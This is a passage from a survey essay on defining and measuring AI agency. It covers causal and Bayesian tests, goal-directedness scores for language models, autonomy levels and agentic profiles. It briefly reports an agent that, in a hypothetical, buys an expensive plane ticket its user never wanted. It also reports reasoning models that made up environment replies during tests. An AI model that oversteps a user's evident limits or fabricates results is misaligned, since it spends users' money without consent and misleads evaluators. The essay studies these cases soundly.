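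The same method can separate ends from means. If the ice is made so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side, its best choice changes, so it also adapts to the ice. But if an experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. With enough such experiments, and under some strong assumptions, an algorithm can identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. One assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change, which no real system does.

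The thermostat is a harder case. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 17, and an electrician rewires the heater so that "on" cools the room. The thermostat switches the heater on and leaves it on even as the room falls to 15 degrees, because its rule hasn't changed. By this definition it isn't an agent, although Franklin and Graesser had accepted it as one.

But the thermostat's designers would have made the switch work the other way round if they had known about the wiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and they treat trained systems in the same way. For example, reinforcement learning might train a controller to keep a room near 20 degrees with an ordinary heater. If the heater is rewired after training ends and the policy is frozen, the controller will still choose "on" in a cold room, as the thermostat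 does. If the heater were rewired during training, "on" would earn less reward in a cold room, and the policy would gradually reverse. On their account, the training process is therefore an agent, but the finished policy generally is not.

The case extends to a language model with a tool that controls the heater. Suppose the surrounding software puts each temperature reading and the model's earlier choices into the prompt. The model switches the heater on, and the readings then fall. A capable model would probably switch it off or report a fault, even though its parameters are frozen. Its policy has changed if the policy is a rule that takes in only the current temperature, because the model now chooses "off" at 15 degrees, but not if the rule takes in the whole record.

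The definition can be interpreted either way. Kenton and colleagues want the change to last over many rounds so that the system can learn from earlier ones. If each temperature reading is a round, the model with its record passes. If each round starts with an empty prompt, the model makes the same mistake every morning and fails, unless someone adds a sentence about the wiring. A model that saw only the current temperature would have nothing to adapt to, so whether a model counts as an agent on this test depends partly on what the software around it stores.

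Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, because these systems work within objectives that someone programmed in advance. Kenton and colleagues agree that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, but they count the creator as part of the agent rather than deny that an agent exists. If the coding agent reliably adapts to obstacles in order to produce a working program, though, it seems odd to deny that it pursues that goal merely because a programmer supplied it.

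The test is most useful for separating what a system aims at from what it merely affects. Earlier work proposed a safer content recommender that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and concluded that it would have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. But developers usually build that model from records of past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to the recommended content, the records would be different, and so would the predictions and the policy trained on them. By the causal test, the recommender would be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though nobody gave it that goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on this account.

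### Agent or device?

An experimenter can't always rewire a system, and may have only a record of what it did. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a test that needs nothing more. They turn Dennett's stances into two rival explanations of the record. A device responds to its inputs by some direct rule, while an agent mostly does whatever best serves some goal. If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

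P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand.

For example, a system in a grid can move in four directions, and it takes ten steps in a straight line.

- If it is a device that moves at random, the probability of those ten steps is (1/4)¹⁰, or about 0.00000095.
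- If it is an agent that makes the right move 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, provided that its goal lies straight ahead. With 100 equally likely goals, of which only one fits, that falls to about 0.0035.

The agent explanation is still some 3,700 times more probable than a random device, the only kind compared so far, but the strength of this evidence for a goal depends on which devices are compared. Suppose a device always moves in the same direction, and each of the four directions is equally likely. The probability of the same ten steps is then 1/4, which makes this device about 70 times more probable than the agent explanation.

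The device model that Orseau and colleagues used in their own grid falls between these two. It starts by giving every move in a given situation the same probability, then raises a move's probability each time the system makes that move there. If the situation looks the same at every step, the probability of ten identical moves is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13, which is also about 0.0035. The device and agent models therefore tie when there are 100 possible goals. With only four goals, the number in their grid, the agent model is again favored by about 25 to 1.

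The experiments used a triangle that moved among walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
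| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then another, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents may not switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |

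The clumsy route to the balloon still counts as an agent's because no simple rule in the device model would produce it. The last two rows describe the same path, and its classification depends on whether the list of possible agents includes ones that can switch goals. The result therefore depends as much on which agents are considered as on which devices are.

More varied behaviour can help to settle such cases. If the thing in the grid went round a wall and carried on towards the same square, that would rule out a device that always moves one way. It might still be a device that follows walls, so it would help to see how it handles other obstacles too. This is a good reason to accept Dung's requirement that a goal be evident in many kinds of situation.

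A thermostat is a borderline case on this test, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally short. Dennett thought it was the simplest artefact the intentional stance could apply to. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, is a much clearer case of having a goal. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. On the causal test, however, the network does not have that goal. Its parameters were fixed before it played, so if the rules changed to favour the player with less territory, it would go on proposing the same moves.

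Kenton and colleagues criticise the probability test for considering only what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The rock may not be the best example, since "it stays where it is" describes it very briefly as a device. The criticism applies better to complicated behaviour that suits a goal by luck. They also object that when a system makes only one choice between two options, the record is too short to favour either explanation.

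### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency requires choices like these. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. They argue that an observer judging each of these four properties must make a commitment that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the four commitments together a reference frame.

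A coding agent's boundary can be drawn around the model alone or around the model and its software, and the two have different inputs and outputs. Identifying the source of an action also requires choosing which variables to include in the causal diagram. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own test depends on this choice. If the diagram leaves out the real decision, their algorithm will label one of that decision's effects as the decision.

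Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees. In reinforcement learning, a reward that is always zero makes every policy optimal, so behaviour alone can never rule that reward out. Something else, such as a preference for simple explanations, has to exclude goals that explain nothing. Adaptation has the same problem. A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes but never changes its rule, and adaptation could mean either kind of change. Whether the language model with the rewired heater passes depends on which one we require.

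A frame can even change the number of agents. Kenton and colleagues analyse a reinforcement learning program with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, these are two agents with different goals: the actor's is to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic's is to predict reward accurately. In a coarser model, the whole program is one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as correct. Anthropic's count of several agents (a lead model and its subagents) and the user's count of one could both be correct in the same way.

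Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Their argument is philosophical, and they say a formal proof is still to come. Speed is relative to a frame too, but people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed, and some frames are plainly better for some purposes. Evidence also narrows the options. For example, if a system takes a detour round a wall, that counts against its being one of the simplest devices, whatever anyone prefers. Evidence probably can't settle where to draw the boundary or which changes in behaviour are interesting. Abel and colleagues leave the choice of frame as an open problem and mention that Dennett's standard of predictive usefulness might help solve it.

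### Measuring how hard a language model tries

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take the goal as given and measure how fully a model pursues it. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This separates effort from skill, since a weak model that does its best is fully goal-directed even if it fails. Their measure is

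GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score within the model's capabilities − random score)

so that 1 means full use of the model's abilities and 0 means no better than chance. For example, suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it actually builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

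The experiments took place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a careful model would measure repeatedly and average the results. A second task was to build two towers as equal in height as possible, which required reasoning but no measuring. In a third, the model had to build those two towers while 20% of its actions failed at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The fourth task combined all these elements.

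The researchers estimated what each model could do by testing its component skills separately, such as measuring a single block, and running 10,000 simulations of how well a model with those skills would do if it used them fully. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, even on tasks with five blocks or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and they fell short by so little on the measuring and combined tasks that the gap might not be real. The others often took too few measurements to know which blocks were tallest, although many could estimate a height reasonably well when that was their only task. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the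 measure captures something about the model and not just each puzzle.

These results, from March and April 2025, describe models that are now old. They also leave out models trained to reason at length, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. A high score isn't always desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical rules limit how people may pursue a goal, as when someone wants to make money but won't commit fraud.

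The score also depends on which skills the researchers count as relevant, and it can't show whether a system has a goal, since the experimenter supplies one. A working thermostat would score close to 1, higher than most of the language models, if the researchers counted only reading the temperature and working the switch as its capabilities.

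## Autonomy, underspecified goals and degrees of agency

Everitt and colleagues could score how hard a model tried because they had told it exactly what counted as success. People who hand work to an agent are rarely so precise, and many functional definitions treat this imprecision as the reason for having an agent. In the functional half of the two-part description, an agent "autonomously pursues underspecified goals". This means that it works without direction or approval from its principal, on instructions that leave some or all of the steps open.

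Autonomy and underspecified goals can occur separately. A program that runs a fixed script every night unsupervised is highly autonomous, though its instructions leave nothing open. A system that plans an open-ended task but waits for a person to approve every step has an underspecified goal and very little autonomy. To fit the description, a system has to work out at least some of the steps and carry them out without asking about each one.

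### One trip, three instructions

Suppose someone in Leeds has a meeting in London and wants software to arrange the journey. They could write a script that opens a specific railway company's website, selects the 8.15 on 3 November, pays with the stored card and forwards the receipt. They could give it a goal with constraints, such as "get me to London by noon on 3 November and home that night, for under £120". Or they could just write "sort out my travel".

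The script settles every step, so if the 8.15 is full, the program has no other step to try. The constrained goal leaves the means open. The software may pick a train or a coach, or split the journey between two tickets, but anyone can tell from the bookings whether it succeeded. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses "underspecification" to mean leaving the means open in this way.

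The request "Sort out my travel" leaves the goal unclear. It could mean booking a hotel, planning next month's holiday or getting a refund for a cancelled train. Before anyone can say whether the job is done, the user has to specify the goal, or the software has to ask or guess from the calendar. With a goal this vague, the software may do the wrong task well, whereas the likely mistake with a constrained goal is taking a poor route to the right result.

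An instruction that leaves the means open can be hard to distinguish from one with a vague goal. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user's goal seems clear, but the instruction leaves out a limit so obvious that nobody would think to write it down.

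A more detailed instruction can also make a task harder. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) counts a goal with constraints as more complex than the same goal without them. The £120 limit rules out some options, so the software has to search harder for one that works. How much an instruction leaves out is therefore a poor measure of how hard the task is.

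Machine-learning researchers also use "underspecification" for a fault in training. Suppose two models find equally cheap tickets in testing. One has learned to compare fares, while the other has learned to pick the top result, which was always the cheapest on the test site. They will behave differently on a site that sorts by departure time. The training was underspecified because it could produce either model. Nobody intends this kind of gap, whereas a user who leaves the route open usually does so on purpose. Chan and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues on the training fault when they introduce their own, different sense of the word.

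### Being able to act alone and being allowed to

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel understand an AI system's autonomy as its capacity to act without external direction or control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. In the Leeds example, the two definitions give different results if the model can buy the ticket by itself but the company running the service requires the user to click before any payment. The system is then more autonomous by the first definition than by the second. The reverse happens when a user gives a card and full permission to a program that gets stuck at the first login page.

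Bent reports two terms that Whitt proposed in 2024. "Agenticity" is how capably a system achieves complex goals with little supervision, and "agentiality" is how far the user has authorised it to represent them. Agentiality is close to the legal sense of agency, which also depends on a relationship with a principal. The words are easy to confuse, but people need the distinction because a capable system that buys a ticket without authority fails differently from an authorised one that fails to buy it, and the remedies differ.

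Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, where "intention" means only an impetus for action. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can do very little, so its agency is low, but if it processes sums in the background all day without supervision, its autonomy is high. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Other writers use the two words interchangeably, so a claim that one product is "more autonomous" than another may mean that it has more tools or that it stops less often for feedback.

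### Agency as a matter of more and less

If both halves of "autonomously pursues underspecified goals" come in degrees, it makes sense to ask how much of an agent a system is. Casper and colleagues picked systems for their index using four properties from Chan and colleagues, who had declined to define agency as a yes-or-no matter. On Chan and colleagues' account, a system has more agency the more it shows underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning, particularly in combination.

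Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up their bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system would take only the topic and go through the related work on the internet unaided. The user would no longer need, or be able, to specify which papers were relevant. Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They insist that people are still responsible, just as an employer is liable for the harm done by a carelessly hired employee.

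AlphaGo would rate highly on three of the properties, since its designers gave it the objective of winning without telling it which moves to make, and it looked many moves ahead. Its impact was much less direct, because a person placed its stones. A chatbot without tools also gets open-ended requests, such as writing a wedding speech, but it affects the world only through the people who read its answers.

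Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, with some overlap with the other three properties. Their example of autonomy without agency is a factory robot that runs for long periods with no operator but affects only the product it is making. This example fits badly with their own scheme, because such a robot acts on the world with no human in between and so should score well on directness. Since low scores on the other properties would reduce its agency without eliminating it, they would have done better to say that a robot with a scripted routine has very little agency.

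Shavit and colleagues use the word "agenticness" for how far a system can reach difficult goals in complicated surroundings, adjusting as it goes and with little supervision. They see no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4, the leading OpenAI model of the time, and break agenticness into four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only labels questions as one or the other.
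- Environmental complexity depends on such things as the number of domains, parties and tools involved. A program that plays every board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than an automated system that follows rules.
- Independent execution is how reliably the system achieves its goals with limited human intervention.

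The first and last of these resemble properties in the earlier scheme. Adaptability is a useful addition. If the trains are on strike on 3 November, the script fails, while a more adaptable system books a coach, even though nobody mentioned strikes. Shavit and colleagues also say that agenticness is distinct from generality, the breadth of what a system can do. It is hard to see how, because a system scores higher on two of their four components if it can handle a wider range of goals or games. On their account, a Waymo car would presumably become more agentic if it could also do an unrelated task, such as preparing a tax return.

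*AI Agents That Matter* collected factors from existing definitions, and these fall into three clusters. The first concerns the environment and goals, and includes factors such as a long time horizon or unexpected changes. The second concerns supervision and the user interface, and includes whether people can instruct the system in ordinary language, a factor missing from the other two schemes. The third concerns system design, and covers tool use, planning routines and a language model that drives the control flow.

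Including design makes the list a more faithful record of how people talk, but a worse measure of what a system can do. The same paper compared elaborate agent designs on 164 programming problems with a simple method called "warming", which calls one model up to five times, gradually increasing the randomness, until its code passes the example tests. It found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best of the elaborate designs, one of which cost over 50 times more. Judged on the design cluster alone, the elaborate systems would still count as more agentic.

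### Four scales and a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go furthest in turning such lists into levels. In a 2025 paper, they compared seven definitions, from Russell and Norvig's to the one by Shavit and colleagues, and drew out four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A system's agentic profile is its level on each dimension. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, published in *Nature* in August 2026, uses the same four dimensions. The levels below come from the 2025 paper.

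Three of the dimensions are simple ladders:

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task, with the principal directly overseeing the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks while the principal stands ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex series of actions | A family of similar tasks, such as board games |
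| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions | A goal split into subgoals, each pursued fairly directly | Several domains that call for different abilities |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Many subgoals to balance and put in order, some of them hard | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight or control | All of the above, plus forming its own goals and interpreting underspecified ones | Every human cognitive task |

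The autonomy ladder adapts the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers, a standards body, set for driverless cars. For those cars the task is always driving, so "all tasks" has a fixed meaning, but the phrase is less clear elsewhere. A thermostat could be rated A.5 because it does its whole job without oversight, or A.1 because it does only one of the many jobs involved in running a house. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't think full autonomy is generally desirable, because the principal loses control. They make an exception for systems that are well aligned, limited in capability and wholly contained in their effects.

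Efficacy is how far a system can change its environment, combined with how much that environment matters. An AI adviser that recommends trades has less of it than one that executes trades worth millions. The kinds of environment are simulated, mediated (the system affects the real world only through people) and physical. Together they give this matrix:

| Kind of environment | Can only observe | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
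| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, each step down or to the right adds one level for systems that can do more than observe. A thermostat has a constrained effect on a physical room, so it gets E.3, the same level as a system with complete control of a simulated world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a heuristic and accept that its weights may need to change.

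A bigger gap is that no row suits a coding agent that deletes a company's customer database. The database isn't simulated, no person intervenes between the agent and the deletion, and the definition of a physical environment mentions tangible objects. No row suits the agent that executes trades either, although it is their own example of high efficacy. A fourth row for real digital environments would fix this, and it would be the most relevant row for most current agents.

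Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring an agent's impact by its empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions can influence what its sensors will later receive. They scale it from 0 to 1 and separate constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact at 0.33 and 0.67. The measure would suit a robot in a room. But it would badly understate the effect on everyone else of an agent that sends a thousand emails and never sees the replies, because the emails change little that the agent will later sense.

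Goal complexity is the dimension most relevant to underspecified goals, but its levels are puzzling. The ability to interpret underspecified objectives appears only at GC.5, the top level, together with an unbounded ability to form new goals. "Underspecified" must mean that the end is vague, as in "sort out my travel". If it meant only that the means were left open, nearly every agent would belong at GC.5, since finding means is what agents do. But a chatbot can respond to a vague request by asking which trip the user has in mind, without forming any goals of its own, so the two abilities probably belong on separate levels.

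Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo gets A.3 because it chose its moves without oversight but needed people to start and end games and to deal with technical trouble. Its efficacy is low because it could affect only the game, and only within the rules. ChatGPT-3.5 has higher efficacy because its answers can influence what people think and do, but it has less autonomy than AlphaGo because a person has to start each task and check the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, could carry out longer series of actions with tools such as a browser. Of the four systems, it is the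 most similar to the coding agent among the test systems. The Waymo car changes the physical world directly and often irreversibly, and has to balance safety, speed and comfort, though it may ask remote staff for help in unusual cases.

AlphaGo's goal complexity level, GC.2, is the assignment most open to dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to a maze, which is more complex if it is larger and offers more choices at each junction. By that comparison, winning at Go is about as complex as a goal can be, and they mention in a footnote that the game has more possible variations than the universe has atoms. They still give AlphaGo a low level because it pursues a single goal. They also suggest measuring complexity by how long a human would need for the same task, or by the length of the shortest description of the goal, and "win at Go" is very short. These measures can rank the same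 two systems in opposite orders, so a level on this ladder means little unless we know which measure it is based on.

### What is left for the user to do

Feng and colleagues ask what role remains for the user, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask which tasks a system can do alone. Scales like this have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote control of undersea vehicles. It adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues.

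To show that autonomy is a design decision, Feng and colleagues run one request through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer. The request comes from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

At level 1, the user is an operator. They plan the work and do most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request and completes lines of code. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. They edit the agent's plan and split the work with it, and might leave the reading to the agent while doing the data analysis themselves. The user and agent can work on different tasks at once, and the user can take over at any point.

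At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who can comment on the plan and say which literature deserves more attention, but may be unable to edit the agent's work directly. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan without asking for comments and turns to the user only when it needs a password, cannot get past an obstacle or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The agent finds its own data, rewrites its own draft and delivers a finished report.

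The Leeds traveller could have the same choice. A level 3 agent would ask whether they prefer an early start or a higher fare, a level 4 agent would choose and then ask them to confirm payment, and a level 5 agent would buy the tickets without asking. The same model could be used at all three levels. This is an advantage over a scale of tasks, because a person chooses the level and can be asked to justify it.

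Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, so a user need not be human. In Anthropic's research system, the lead model is the user of each subagent. A subagent that searches without interruption and then returns its findings may be at level 4 or 5 relative to the lead model, while the person who typed the question had a chance to correct the plan. Autonomy on this account is always relative to a particular user, and a single number for the whole system would hide the difference. Similarly, the Waymo car's passenger can do little more than observe, but remote staff who help in unusual cases are more like consultants.

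These levels are harder to measure than to describe. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches some pass mark *T*, it is at level 5. If not, the evaluators repeat the tasks with approvals, then with consultation, and so on. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches *T*.

This would partly measure competence, which they wanted to keep separate. For example, a bad travel agent that never consults anyone and books the wrong day half the time is at level 5 by design. It would fail the first round of the evaluation and be rated level 4 or lower, because it needs help that it never asks for. The procedure measures how much involvement an agent needs in order to succeed, but a developer has to observe the agent in use to learn how much it will request.

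### A threshold before the scale

Bent combines a threshold with a scale, so not every machine needs a score. To meet the threshold, a system must have a meaningful and persistent effect on its environment, show goal-directed behaviour, and keep a representation of the environment's state between interactions. To count as goal-directed, the system must plan over several steps and its goals must adapt to the environment, which excludes "fixed optimization targets".

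AlphaGo had a fixed goal, to win at Go, so a literal reading of the second condition excludes it. It does seem to meet the other conditions, at least within one game, because its moves persist on the board, it keeps track of the position, and Bent allows for abstract environments.

But Bent counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, even though its one objective is to clean the floor. It adapts how it pursues that objective, by going round furniture and returning to its charger. AlphaGo also adapted its play to its opponent's moves, so either both are agents or neither is. Counting both seems right, because otherwise a coding agent would fail to qualify whenever its user insisted on one result. The condition would be better if it required adaptable means but not adaptable goals.

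A chatbot without tools is an easier case. Bent excludes simple chatbots because they have no meaningful effect on their environment, keep no persistent record of its state and have no goal beyond the next response. The last two reasons are weaker than the first, because ordinary software can put earlier messages back into the prompt, which lets the chatbot pursue an aim through a long conversation. The first reason depends on ignoring effects that pass through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count those effects, which is why they rate ChatGPT-3.5 higher than AlphaGo on efficacy. A chatbot's bad medical advice certainly affects someone who follows it. But if influence through readers counted in full, a railway timetable would also rate fairly high, so Bent is probably right to require more of an agent.

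Bent grades systems that pass on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Each has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. Bent rates a personal assistant that remembers its user's preferences, keeps a calendar, plans travel and makes calls as intermediate on everything except learning. It only reaches the threshold there because it updates preferences but doesn't otherwise improve much. The vacuum cleaner does best on temporal coherence and autonomy, because it stores maps and can look after itself, and worst on learning.

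Lassiter and Bent later matched the five dimensions to existing metrics, so that evaluators could replace such judgements with numbers. One metric for environmental interaction scores how well a system finds its way to a place over *N* trials:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here *S*ᵢ is 1 if trial *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the route taken. A robot that reaches its goal twice, once by the shortest route of 10 metres and once by a detour of 20 metres, scores (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75. The score measures how well the robot navigates, but a poor navigator can be as much an agent as a good one. Orseau and colleagues classified their triangle as an agent even when it took a clumsy route to the balloon.

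### Whether autonomy belongs to the system

Because the same model can be at any level from 1 to 5, autonomy may be a property of a particular deployment rather than of an AI system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives this view some support. It analysed millions of interactions to see how much autonomy people grant the company's agents. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The tool may have improved and its users may have learned to intervene less, but these figures can't separate the two effects.

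Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of the evidence is that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found a model able to do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a human would need, and a model may finish the same task much faster. There may well be an overhang, but the difference between these figures doesn't measure its size.

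A defender of the scales can accept the objection and rate deployments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already call profiles dynamic and say that one model's profile may vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. Feng and colleagues apply the same idea in their proposal for autonomy certificates. An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after a change such as adding a tool that can alter a database.

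In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it, looking at its possible impact and the oversight it allows for. This avoids the cost and danger of running the agent. Feng and colleagues reply that code doesn't reveal how users and agents actually interact. If the code asks for approval before every payment and the traveller clicks "yes" without reading, an inspector will classify the traveller as an approver, though in practice they are only an observer. Code inspection can therefore show how much autonomy a deployment permits, but finding out how much it has in practice requires usage data.

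### Comparing profiles and drawing lines

Another complaint about profiles is that they often can't be ranked. One system clearly has more agency than another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By the published levels, Claude 3.5 with tools has more agency than AlphaGo, because they tie on autonomy and Claude is higher on every other dimension. But three of the six possible pairs can't be ranked this way. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but is lower on every other dimension. The Waymo car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality, and it also has less generality than ChatGPT-3.5.

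Adding up the levels would produce a ranking, but an unreliable one, because it depends on how each dimension is weighted. With equal weights, the Waymo car scores 14 and Claude 13. If generality counts double, they tie at 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads 19 to 18. The scales don't specify how many steps of generality are worth one step of efficacy.

Most of the difficulty in ranking these systems comes from generality. If one leaves it out, as Shavit and colleagues meant to, the Waymo car scores at least as high as both language models on every remaining dimension, and AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 are the only pair that still can't be ranked. There is a case for leaving it out, because being unable to translate a poem doesn't seem to make a driverless car any less of an agent. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to help regulators match rules to risks, and generality matters for that. They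 also don't need a single ranking, since a road-safety authority can look at efficacy and an employer worried about supervision can look at autonomy.

Even the best scale still needs a cut-off when someone has to decide which systems a rule covers. Casper and colleagues needed one for their index, as did Staufer and colleagues, and legislators need one too. According to the think tank interface's *AI agent classification*, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once a vehicle reaches certain levels of autonomy, and liability should shift in a similar way for AI agents that leave users little control.

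A scale at least makes the choice of cut-off visible. People can argue about whether liability should move at level 4 or level 5, which is more useful than arguing about whether a product is "really" an agent, and they can choose a different level for a different rule. But a cut-off also gives developers a reason to design products that fall under the lighter rules. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can earn money unaided and another that needs a single approval to do the same, and point out that the risks are similar. If the law drew its line between them, a developer could qualify for the lighter rules by adding an approval button that users press out of habit.

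## A general-purpose model connected to scaffolding

The structural half of the two-part description defines an agent as a general-purpose model connected to scaffolding, which is the software around the model. An approval button, for example, is part of the scaffolding, so a developer who removes it changes the agent without retraining the model. Chatbots and fixed workflows also have software around their models, so a structural definition has to specify how the parts connect as well as list them.

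### Compound systems and scaffolding

The broadest term for such arrangements is "compound AI system". *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces it to a post by Zaharia and colleagues (2024) from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university laboratory. They wrote that the best results increasingly came from several components working together instead of from a language model alone. According to *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), they defined a compound system as one that tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components.

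This definition doesn't require a goal, a tool or even a language model. AlphaGo satisfies the definition because it combines neural networks with a search procedure. A chatbot without tools also satisfies it if a second model checks the chatbot's replies.

Chen and colleagues narrow the idea by requiring at least one language model. They write a compound system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* is the set of other components, such as tools or a document store, and *D* is the design that connects them. They treat agents as one of four dimensions of compound systems, alongside retrieving documents, handling images and sound, and coordinating the components.

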